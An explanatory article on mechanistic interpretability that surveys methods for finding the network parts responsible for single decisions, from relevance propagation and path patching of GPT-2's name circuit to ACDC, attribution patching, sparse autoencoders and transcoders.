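# Finding the part of a large neural network that explains one decision

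## What does it mean to explain one decision by a part of a network?

Researchers can isolate a part of a neural network that accounts for one of its decisions, and they were doing so for small networks by the early 2020s. In March 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, extended such explanations, in partial form, to a production language model by tracing individual answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the resulting graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps behind an output.

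A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations that use weights, which are numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights can compute every intermediate value, but there are enormously many of these values and almost none are labeled. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain this arithmetic in a way a person can follow. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

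A subnetwork is any subset of a network's parts, together with the connections between them. A circuit is a subnetwork that someone proposes as the explanation of a behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) deliberately use a practical definition, in which a circuit is a small selection of parts and links that, on its own, largely matches the whole model's performance on a given task. They point out that the circuit one finds then depends on how one divides up the network, selects the parts and scores the result.

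### From tokens to logits

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces one new token at a time. It begins by converting each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. At each token position this vector starts a running sum, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own result back:

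stream after layer i = stream after layer i − 1 + attention output + MLP output

The stream does no processing itself. It is a sum, so one can split the final total into each layer's contribution.

Attention heads are the units that move information from earlier token positions to the current one. Elhage and colleagues separate each head into two halves. The QK (query-key) computation compares the current position with the earlier ones and produces the attention pattern, a set of weights that add up to one and determine where the head draws information from. The OV (output-value) computation determines what the head copies from each position. If x(j) is the residual stream at position j, the head's output at position i is the sum over j of A(i, j) · W_O W_V x(j), where A(i, j) is the attention weight from the QK half and the matrix product W_O W_V is the OV half.

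In very small models, this split is enough to explain particular mistakes completely. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with a single layer of attention and nothing else, and described a head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". From either preposition, the QK half attends to "keep". The OV half then adds the contribution from "keep", which boosts both "mind" and "bay" whichever preposition came last. So the head also makes the trivial error of promoting "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

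The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of MLP neurons, each of which computes a number from the stream and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a logit, or score, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. In most of this research, the "decision" is the single next token the model predicts. Researchers usually measure it as a logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer.

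### What can serve as a part

The largest units are whole layers, then their attention and MLP blocks, then individual attention heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses heads and whole MLP blocks, and counts 234 of them in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and 1,188 in Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. A person could read through a list that long. But *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the methods paper behind the March 2025 result, argues that components of this size each play many unrelated roles, so naming one explains little.

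Neurons are much finer units. The models that Li and Subramani examined have between 229,376 and 350,208 of them. Many neurons, however, are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. The commonly suspected cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over several neurons. The residual stream has a similar shortage of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Superposition is still a hypothesis, though, and in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute the common conclusion that it makes neurons poor units for circuits.

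Researchers who accept that conclusion look for features instead. A feature is a direction or learned unit inside a model that is active for a recognisable concept, such as Texas or the start of an acronym. To find features, researchers train a second network to re-express the first network's activity using far more units, only a few of which are active at once. Ameisen and colleagues trained sets of up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features tend to be easier to label than neurons, but they belong to the second network, which only approximates the original model.

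The weights can also be split up. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) write the QK matrix of a head as a sum of simple pieces, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …. Each piece pairs one direction in the stream at the current position (u) with one direction at an earlier position (v), and σ is the pairing's strength. In the circuits they traced, most connections into a head ran through a single piece.

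### Heat maps, task circuits and per-prompt circuits

A familiar way to explain a decision is a heat map, which colours the words of a prompt or the pixels of an image by how much each influenced the output. The map doesn't show how the model computed the output from the input, and two models could produce the same map through quite different computations. A circuit is a claim about that computation.

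Most circuits in the older literature are task circuits, each meant to explain many inputs of the same kind. *Query Circuits* (2025) calls much the same thing a "capability circuit". The best-known example is for a task in which the model completes a sentence with a name. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next token is "Mary". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) recounts how researchers accounted for this behaviour with 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Subject-inhibition (S-inhibition) heads then steer later heads away from the repeated name, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the heads in each group by layer and number. For example,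 head 9 in layer 9 is a name mover.

A per-prompt circuit explains the output on one particular input, and it can differ in important ways from the task circuit. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for every prompt of this type that GPT-2 small answered correctly. The circuits fell into two distinct clusters, according to whether the sentence first mentions the recipient before or after the giver. In both clusters, head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, copies the recipient's name, but it receives different signals. When the recipient comes second, as Kelly does in a sentence that opens with Jack and Kelly, four other heads mark the name as the second item in a pair, and the name mover uses that mark to find it. When the recipient comes first, there is no such mark, and the circuit relies on vaguer cues about repeated structure. A list of the 26 heads in the task circuit would not show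 this difference. In Pythia-160M, another small open model, the same method gave more and smaller clusters, which followed the surface wording of the sentences.

How well a task circuit matches the circuit for a single input depends heavily on the size of the units. Li and Subramani took 1,000 inputs for each of six tasks and selected the highest-scoring 10% of units as the circuit for each input. They then built the task circuit from the units that appeared in at least half of these per-input circuits. With heads and MLP blocks as units, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a per-input circuit under one scoring method and 78.4% under another. With neurons as units, the medians were 3.9% and 4.5%, so a task circuit made of neurons explains little about any one answer.

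Inferring a model's general algorithm from an explanation of one decision is also unreliable. In a joint review by five research organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others describe per-prompt graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. Such a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 without directly showing how it adds numbers in general.

### Scoring a circuit by switching parts off

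To test whether a part matters, researchers ablate it, which means they remove its contribution by putting another value in its place and see how the output changes. The seemingly minor choice of replacement value can change the test's result.

Zero ablation, the simplest option, sets the activation to zero. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that zero is usually outside the range the network encountered in training, so some of the damage may come from the value being unusual. Mean ablation inserts the unit's average activation over a dataset, which keeps what is common to all inputs and removes what is specific to the current one. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for instance, averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. The average can still be a value that never occurs. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of two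 neurons whose joint activations all lie on a circle, so their average is the empty centre.

Resample ablation replaces a unit's activation with the one it had on another, randomly drawn input, so the inserted value is always a natural one. It can give a different answer from mean ablation. Suppose a neuron takes the value 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half, and a later unit responds only to values above 8. Mean ablation inserts a 5, so the later unit never responds, but under resample ablation it responds half the time. If researchers choose the other input to differ from the original only in the point at issue ("The parent" in place of "The parents"), they call the procedure activation patching. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that the ablation method partly determines which circuit scores best, so a score means little unless the method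 is also given.

Arora and colleagues score a circuit C in a model M with two numbers, following earlier work. Let m be the logit difference, averaged over the test inputs. Write m(M) for its value in the intact model, m(C) for its value when everything outside the circuit is ablated, m(M∖C) for its value when the circuit itself is ablated, and m(∅) for its value when every unit is ablated. Then:

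Faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness(C) = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better, because 0 means that none of the behaviour remains without the circuit.

Both scores subtract m(∅) because a fully ablated model still gives some outputs higher logits than others. For the prompt "The parents", "are" is the right verb and "is" the wrong one. Suppose the intact model's logit difference is 4.0. Setting every unit to its average value removes all information about this subject, yet the logit for "are" may still be higher by, say, 1.0. Without the correction, an empty circuit would have a faithfulness of 1.0 / 4.0, or 25%, even though it explains nothing. Now suppose that the circuit alone gives 3.4 and the model without the circuit gives 1.3. Faithfulness is (3.4 −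 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.8, and completeness is (1.3 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.1. For a single decision, the test inputs consist of one prompt, but mean ablation still needs a dataset to supply its averages.

A faithfulness score can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a score of 3.48, for a kind of sentence that tempts readers into a wrong parse. The circuit favoured one continuation far more strongly than the whole model did, which can happen when the ablated parts include some that work against that continuation. The whole network always scores a perfect 1 and 0, so neither figure is informative without the size of the circuit. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) therefore adds minimality, the criterion that every part of the circuit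 is needed.

"Completeness" also has an older, stricter meaning, which *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes alongside the newer one. In the older sense, a circuit is complete if it still behaves like the full model after we remove the same parts from both, whichever parts we choose.

### Two units that can each do the job

Redundancy can make these scores misleading, as two small example networks show. In both, units A and B detect that the subject of a sentence is plural, and each has an activation of 1 on the prompt and 0 when ablated. In the shared network, a later unit combines their activations a and b into a logit difference of 4 × min(1, a + b), so one active unit has the same effect as two. In the backup network, A adds 4a to the logit difference and suppresses B's contribution, which is 4b × (1 − a) and therefore zero when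 A is active.

| Ablated | Shared network: logit difference | Backup network: logit difference | Backup network: amount B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both networks, ablating either unit alone doesn't change the output, so neither unit is necessary. Either unit alone yields the full 4, so each is sufficient. The circuit consisting of A alone has a faithfulness of 1, the best score, and a completeness of 1, the worst. Only A and B together score 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. A search that ablates one unit at a time and keeps those that change the output would find neither unit. A search that keeps discarding units as long as the output is preserved would discard whichever unit it tried first and keep the other.

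In the shared network, A and B both contributed to the output, and there is no good reason to credit one over the other. In the backup network, A supplied the whole contribution and B supplied none. The two columns of logit differences are identical, so switching units off and watching the output cannot show which units each network actually used. That requires looking inside the run with nothing switched off, where B adds nothing in the backup network. Ablation would also mislead if B were a weaker backup. If B could restore only 3 of the 4, ablating A would lower the logit difference by 1, although A had supplied all 4.

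Philosophers of causation have names for both cases. If two children throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it, that is overdetermination. The shared network is an example. If one rock arrives first and the other would have broken the bottle a moment later, that is preemption, as in the backup network. Mueller, who brings these examples to interpretability, notes that researchers had already documented preemption in language models, where "backup heads" take over when another head fails. As of 2024, Mueller wrote, nobody had shown pure overdetermination in a large language model, and separate causes usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Chen and colleagues have since reported either-or arrangements in the circuits of language models, typically joining several backup paths for the same function.

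One remedy is to test in both directions. Noising ablates a unit in the normal run to test whether it is necessary, while denoising restores a unit in a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient. In the shared network, restoring either A or B to the fully ablated run raises the output from 0 to 4, so denoising finds both units where noising found neither. If the output were instead 4 × a × b, the network would need both units at once. Ablating either would then lower the output from 4 to 0, and restoring either alone would leave it at 0, so noising would find both units and denoising neither. Chen and colleagues recommend combining the two procedures for this reason.

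A part of a network may be necessary for a decision and still explain little about it, because some parts are necessary for nearly everything the network does. When Li and Subramani ablated the circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks for one task, performance on an unrelated task fell about as much as when they ablated the unrelated task's own circuit.

### Four tests of feasibility

Explaining one decision of a large network in this sense is feasible to the extent that a method passes four tests.

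1. The model is large. It is a system of the kind people use for real work, which rules out one-layer demonstrations and GPT-2 small.
2. The units are readable. A person can tell what each one responds to; a faithful circuit of ten thousand unlabelled neurons fails.
3. Any prompt will do, and the researcher needs no hypothesis beforehand. Lindsey and colleagues distinguish methods that test a specific idea from methods that can suggest one, and the GPT-2 name circuit began with a chosen task and sentences built to a template.
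4. Interventions confirm the result. When researchers alter the units that the explanation names, the output of the original model changes as the explanation predicts. This weighs most on explanations built from learned features, because, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, the imitation may reach the same output by a different mechanism.

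## How were the responsible parts found before 2025?

The earliest methods came from image recognition, where researchers wanted to know which pixels had led a network to a label such as "cat". Researchers studying language models relied more on experiments in which they swapped internal activations between two runs. They later automated these experiments, then replaced many of them with estimates that needed less computation. By 2024 they could trace a prediction of a seven-billion-parameter model from a single run, but the trace showed only whole attention heads and layers.

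### Passing relevance back to the pixels

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the network's output score as a quantity to share out. They divide it among the neurons of the last hidden layer, then divide each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and continue down to the pixels. These shares, or relevances, must add up to the same total at every layer:

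f(x) = … = Σ R (layer l + 1) = Σ R (layer l) = … = Σ R (pixels)

This is the conservation rule. A positive relevance counts as evidence for the label and a negative one as evidence against it. In the basic version, neuron k passes its relevance down in proportion to what each input contributed to it:

R(i ← k) = R(k) · a(i)w(i, k) / Σ_h a(h)w(h, k)

Here a(i) is the activation of input neuron i, and w(i, k) is the weight of its connection to k. If the output score is 6 and three neurons contributed 4, 3 and −1 to it, those contributions are their relevances.

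The conservation rule also allows other answers. One could divide the 6 in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, which gives 3, 2.25 and 0.75. The total is still 6, but the third neuron now counts as evidence for a label whose score it lowered. Bach and colleagues give a similar counterexample and conclude that a decomposition can obey the rule without being unique or meaningful. The basic formula also produces very large values when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9, a neuron with a relevance of 2 passes down 100 and −98, so usable versions have to modify the formula.

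Relevance propagation gives every hidden neuron a score, but it was mainly used to produce a heat map of the input, and it doesn't test the scores by intervening on the network. Worse, *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) lists at least one variant among the methods whose heat maps stay the same when the network's weights are randomised. A map that doesn't depend on the weights can't explain what the network did with them. A 2025 method called RelP still applies the underlying idea to circuits.

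### A gate for every channel

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, looked for a subnetwork instead of a heat map, and for a separate one for each image. Their units are channels. A channel is the output of one learned filter, a map of where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. They multiply every channel by a number λ, its gate, and leave the network's weights alone. For a single image x, they then adjust all the gates Λ to minimise

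L(f(x), f(x; Λ)) + γ Σ |λ|

The first term grows as the gated network's class probabilities move away from those of the full network. The second grows with the size of the gates, so it pushes them towards zero. γ sets the balance between the two terms. All gates start at 1 and cannot become negative. After 30 steps of gradient descent, the researchers choose the set of gate values with the lowest loss among those that left the top prediction unchanged. The method doesn't use the image's true label, so it also works on images that the network gets wrong.

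On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, VGG-16 needed on average only 13.5% of its channels to keep its top prediction. Pruning the channels with the smallest weights or activations first removed only about 11% before the prediction changed. Switching off the top 1% of the critical channels chosen for each image, or 0.13% of all channels, in the full network lowered accuracy by about 34%. The method also gave a rough account of some errors. When an attacker had altered an image imperceptibly to make the network mislabel it, the gates diverged from those of the original image in the middle layers and resembled the gates typical of the wrong label in the late layers.

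Khakzar and colleagues objected that a small subnetwork can reproduce an output without being the part that produced it. In VGG-16, a neuron outputs 0 unless its total input is positive. Suppose one receives 2 from neuron P and −3 from neuron Q. It outputs 0 and contributes nothing to the decision. If the search removes Q, the neuron outputs 2, and the search may then keep it because it helps restore the original prediction, even though it was inactive when the network made the decision.

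To show how far this can go, they built a pruning algorithm that deliberately removes only active neurons. With 90% of VGG-16 removed, about 69% of the neurons it kept had originally been inactive. For the gate method, the figure was about 8% when the gates started at 1, but random starting values took the result further from the originally active neurons. The method therefore worked tolerably well in practice, but its success depended on a starting value that its inventors had used without discussing why. Minimising their chosen quantity does not rule out keeping inactive neurons.

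Khakzar and colleagues instead proposed scoring each neuron by its contribution in the original run and keeping the neurons with the highest scores. Their faster version multiplies the neuron's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. Their more thorough version, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over 50 steps as the activation grows from zero to its actual value. Both versions give an inactive neuron a score of zero. For a photograph of figs, they generated the image that most strongly excited each selected subnetwork. The images from the contribution-based subnetworks showed figs, while those from the pruned subnetworks were unrelated to the photograph, except for the gate method started at 1.

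Both methods explain a single decision and need no second image for comparison. But they return a selection of channels or neurons, and a person still has to work out what each one detects and what it passes to the next.

### Path patching and the "Mary and John" circuit

The best-known attempt to supply that account for a language model describes the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call this task indirect object identification (IOI). They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the recipient's name a higher logit than the giver's 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

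The experiments need a contrast prompt. The researchers used the same templates with three different names, such as Alice, Bob and Charlie, so that no name repeats and there is no single right answer. Ordinary activation patching captures everything a head influences, including effects that pass through other heads. Path patching isolates the connection from one head, the sender, to one receiver, which is either an input of a later head or the model's final output:

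1. Run the model on the original and the contrast sentence, and store all activations.
2. Run the original sentence again, with the sender set to its contrast value and every other head held at its original value. The MLPs recompute as usual.
3. Record what the receiver would get as input in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, insert the recorded input at the receiver, and let everything after it recompute.
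5. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched run.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Patching the paths from three heads in layers 9 and 10 to the final output sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads, which they called name movers, attend mainly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. When the researchers passed names directly through the OV half of these heads, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

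Next they asked why the name movers look at "Mary" and not at "John". They took the name movers' queries as the receiver, and this led to four S-inhibition heads. Patching these four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads in turn depend on heads that are active at the second "John", where the repetition occurs. What they pass on is partly the repeated name and partly its position, and the position has the larger effect. In the end the circuit had seven groups:

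| Group | Heads | Role in the IOI task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the repetition by another route, through the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
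| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy "Mary" when the regular name movers are off |

The circuit has 26 heads in total. Most of them matter at only one position in the sentence, so the circuit uses 1.1% of all combinations of a head and a token position. When everything else was set to its average over the contrast sentences, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. This figure is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, without the correction for an empty circuit that later faithfulness scores include.

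The circuit did less well on the older, stricter test of completeness. It still behaved like the full model when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups from both. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal made the two models' logit differences differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Such gaps can arise from the backup heads. When the researchers switched off all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over the copying.

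Wang and colleagues used their explanation to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence mentioning the recipient again, GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of the giver had no such effect. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

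This took a lot of manual work for one task in a small model. The circuit also leaves out the model's MLPs, although ablating all the MLPs after the first layer makes it fail the task. The circuit is also an average over many sentences, which hides differences between prompts that Franco and colleagues later traced.

### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the most laborious step, the long series of patching experiments. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections from the output of one part to the input of a later one. The researcher supplies a set of prompts, matching contrast prompts and a threshold τ. ACDC then runs a loop:

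1. Begin with the full graph and start at the output.
2. Take one edge that enters the current part and replace the value it carries with its value on the contrast prompt.
3. Measure how much further the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the intact model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
4. If the increase is smaller than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
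5. Repeat for the other incoming edges, then move to the next part back, until the loop reaches the input.

One test of ACDC was the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On IOI, one run took eight minutes on a single graphics processor and found nine heads, all among the 26 already known.

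The nine heads that ACDC found, out of 26, were enough to perform the task, and a strict threshold is supposed to give a small circuit, so missing the other 17 is not necessarily a poor result. Missing the negative name movers is more serious. These heads lower the score of the right answer, so a search for a circuit that performs well is likely to drop them. ACDC recovered them only with a much lower threshold, which left 443 edges and included many heads that the manual study had not described. ACDC also keeps only one unit when two are redundant.

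The results also depended on choices that are hard to make in advance, such as which values to substitute for the ablated activations. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were certain. ACDC recovered these circuits perfectly with zero ablation but did poorly with values from contrast inputs. On a task about completing Python documentation, zero ablation gave far worse results than contrast values. A researcher studying a new behaviour has no known circuit to show which setting is right. Even for the established tasks, the circuits treated as correct came from researchers who had reported gaps in them.

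### Replacing experiments with gradients

ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge it tests, which becomes expensive as models grow. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates the results of all those experiments at once. Let L be the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference, and e the value that an edge carries. Then:

change in L ≈ (e on the contrast prompt − e on the original prompt) · ∂L/∂e

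The first factor is how much the activation would change. The second is the gradient, the rate at which L responds to a small change in e during the original run. When e is a vector, the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the products. One run on each prompt gives all the activations, and one backward pass, the standard calculation of gradients, gives all the gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored all edges this way and kept those with the largest absolute scores.

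The formula assumes that L changes at a constant rate between the original activation and the contrast value. Suppose a unit has activation 10 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt, and a later unit adds to the logit difference only the amount by which that activation exceeds 8. Patching the first unit lowers the logit difference from 2 to 0. The gradient at 10 is 1, so the estimate is (0 − 10) · 1 = −10, five times the true change of −2. If we swap the two prompts, the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0 even though patching raises the logit difference by 2.

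Errors of this kind are common in real models. In the small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with actual patching and found only a weak relation (R² = 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement). On average the estimates were about twice the true effects. The method also can't use the KL divergence that ACDC relies on, because that divergence is at its minimum of zero in the unaltered run, which makes every gradient zero. Saturation also leads to zero scores when two active units can each produce the full output alone, because a small change in either has no effect.

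Surprisingly, given such rough estimates, the method matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Perhaps ranking the edges correctly matters more than measuring them correctly. The comparison may also overstate the method's accuracy, since Syed and colleagues acknowledge that circuits found by people are imperfect. They recommend running the faster method first and then ACDC on what remains, which improved the result on the documentation task.

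Later work tried to make the approximation more accurate. In a follow-up described in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Michael Hanna and colleagues combine the edge scores with integrated gradients to make the resulting circuits more faithful. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first fifth of the way from 10 to 0 and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.2, and (0 − 10) · 0.2 gives the correct −2. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which also accounts for how the gradient changes.

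### Tracing one run without a second prompt

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, dropped the contrast prompt altogether. Their method uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum. At each layer and token position, they score each term z in that sum by how close it comes to the total y:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A term's importance is its proximity divided by the sum of all the proximities. The algorithm starts at the final state above the last token, keeps the terms whose importance exceeds a threshold, moves to the earlier states that these terms came from, and repeats. Each head's output splits into one term per source position, so the graph also shows which earlier tokens the information came from.

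On IOI, calculating the routes through GPT-2 small took 5 seconds for 50 sentences, whereas ACDC took 8 minutes. The routes consisted largely of the heads that path patching had found, but they also contained several heads that are active for almost any text, such as those that attend to the previous token. These generic heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for contrast sentences.

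The method needs no templates, so it could run on ordinary text and on a larger model, Llama 2 7B. Some of the heads that mattered most for addition and subtraction were among the least important on general web text. A search only for heads that are important on average would have missed them.

The method is fast, but its graph leaves out any part that works directly against the total, much as ACDC left out the negative name movers. Suppose the terms (4, 2), (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to (4, 2). Their importances are 75%, 25% and 0, although removing the third term would change the sum as much as removing the second. The score is also computed without the logits, so it measures how much a part adds to the stream, not how far it favours "Mary" over "John". The method treats the attention weights as fixed numbers, so it shows what a head moved but not why the head attended there. *The Same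 But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, used information flow routes alongside path patching and reports that the routes need no matched prompts but give larger circuits with more generic parts.

### What still stood in the way in 2024

Most of these methods could explain a decision only if the researcher already had a good idea of what kind of decision it was. The researcher had to recognise a task, choose a measure of success and write contrast prompts that differed from the originals only in the relevant respect. The prompts also had to match token by token, which is why the IOI sentences use only single-token names. An arbitrary request to a chatbot usually has no obvious contrast prompt.

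Even for a known task, the contrast can mislead. The original study of the Greater-Than task used contrast prompts with a start year ending in 01, on the assumption that almost any two digits could then follow. Ferrando and Voita found that the heads important for the original prompts were just as important for these, presumably because the model still has to rule out 00. The greater-than heads became less important when they used years ending in 00 instead. Patching against the 01 prompts would therefore cancel out part of the computation under study.

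The other obstacle was that the parts were too large, since whole heads and layers do many jobs. Researchers knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences, but in the IOI circuit these heads mainly mark a position. In the model that completes Python documentation, one head does two jobs at different token positions, and Conmy and colleagues note that their version of ACDC couldn't separate the two jobs.

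The same difficulty affects recent work with these methods. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used attribution and activation patching to find where Qwen3-4B chooses between an early and a late reward. Several methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, roughly the upper half of the model, and especially the attention block of layer 24. But the researchers could also use layers 19 to 31 to determine, with about 95% accuracy, how reliable a chain of reasoning had been up to that point, which is unrelated to rewards.

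## How does an attribution graph trace one answer through a language model?

An attribution graph is a map of one run of a model on one prompt. Its nodes are mostly learned features, and its edges show how much each active feature added to later features and to the answer. The method that Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025 removes both obstacles that remained in 2024. It uses features, which are much smaller units than attention heads, and it needs no contrast prompt. But the researchers must first train a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers, then trace the answer through that network. Most of the method's components came from two papers published in 2024.

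### Features as the units of a circuit

One kind of network that researchers train to find features is the sparse autoencoder. It learns to copy its input, a vector of activations from one place in a language model, such as the residual stream after layer 3. Training penalises activity in its large hidden layer, whose units are the features, so that only a few of them are active at a time. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as a sum:

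x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Here x is the original vector, f₁(x) is the activation of feature 1, v₁ is that feature's direction, and b is a constant. The last term, ε(x), is the part of x that the autoencoder did not reproduce. In Pythia-70M, a very small open model, it made up between 1% and 15% of the variance.

Marks and colleagues kept this error in the circuit as a separate node. Including the error makes the sum equal x exactly, so one can treat features and errors as parts of the model itself. An error node has no readable meaning, but its score shows how much of an effect the features do not account for.

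They then estimated every node's effect on the output with the gradient methods already used for heads and neurons, and kept the nodes with the largest effects. They tested this on grammatical agreement, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to match "athlete". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison makes the features look better than they are, because a single error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. When the researchers removed the error nodes of the residual stream, performance fell sharply.

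To get a circuit small enough to label by hand, they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained. The resulting circuit was readable. Some features detected whether the main subject was singular or plural and directly promoted matching verbs, while others detected the start of the intervening clause and helped move the information about the subject's number to the end of that clause. But the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

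### Stepping over the MLP layers

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how the next MLP layer transforms them. A feature is usually spread over many neurons, and each neuron responds nonlinearly to its input, so the connection between a feature before the layer and a feature after it can change from prompt to prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates some later feature on one input. That single measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

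Their remedy was the transcoder, an idea that others had proposed but not explored. A transcoder has nearly the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to produce the MLP layer's output from the layer's input:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ|z|

The first term is the error of the imitation. The second grows with the total activation of the features, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

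Every feature in a transcoder has two vectors. Its encoder vector determines how strongly it responds to the current content of the stream, and its decoder vector is what it adds to the stream when active. The direct contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer, at the same token position, is therefore

z(i) × (decoder of i · encoder of j)

Suppose feature i has activation 3 and decoder vector (2, 1), and feature j has encoder vector (1, 2). The dot product of the vectors is 4, so feature i contributes 3 × 4 = 12 to feature j. Only the activation depends on the prompt, so one can compute the dot product without running the model. If the earlier feature is at another token position, an attention head has to carry its output across, and the formula also includes that head's OV half and attention weight. Dunefsky and colleagues took the attention weights as given.

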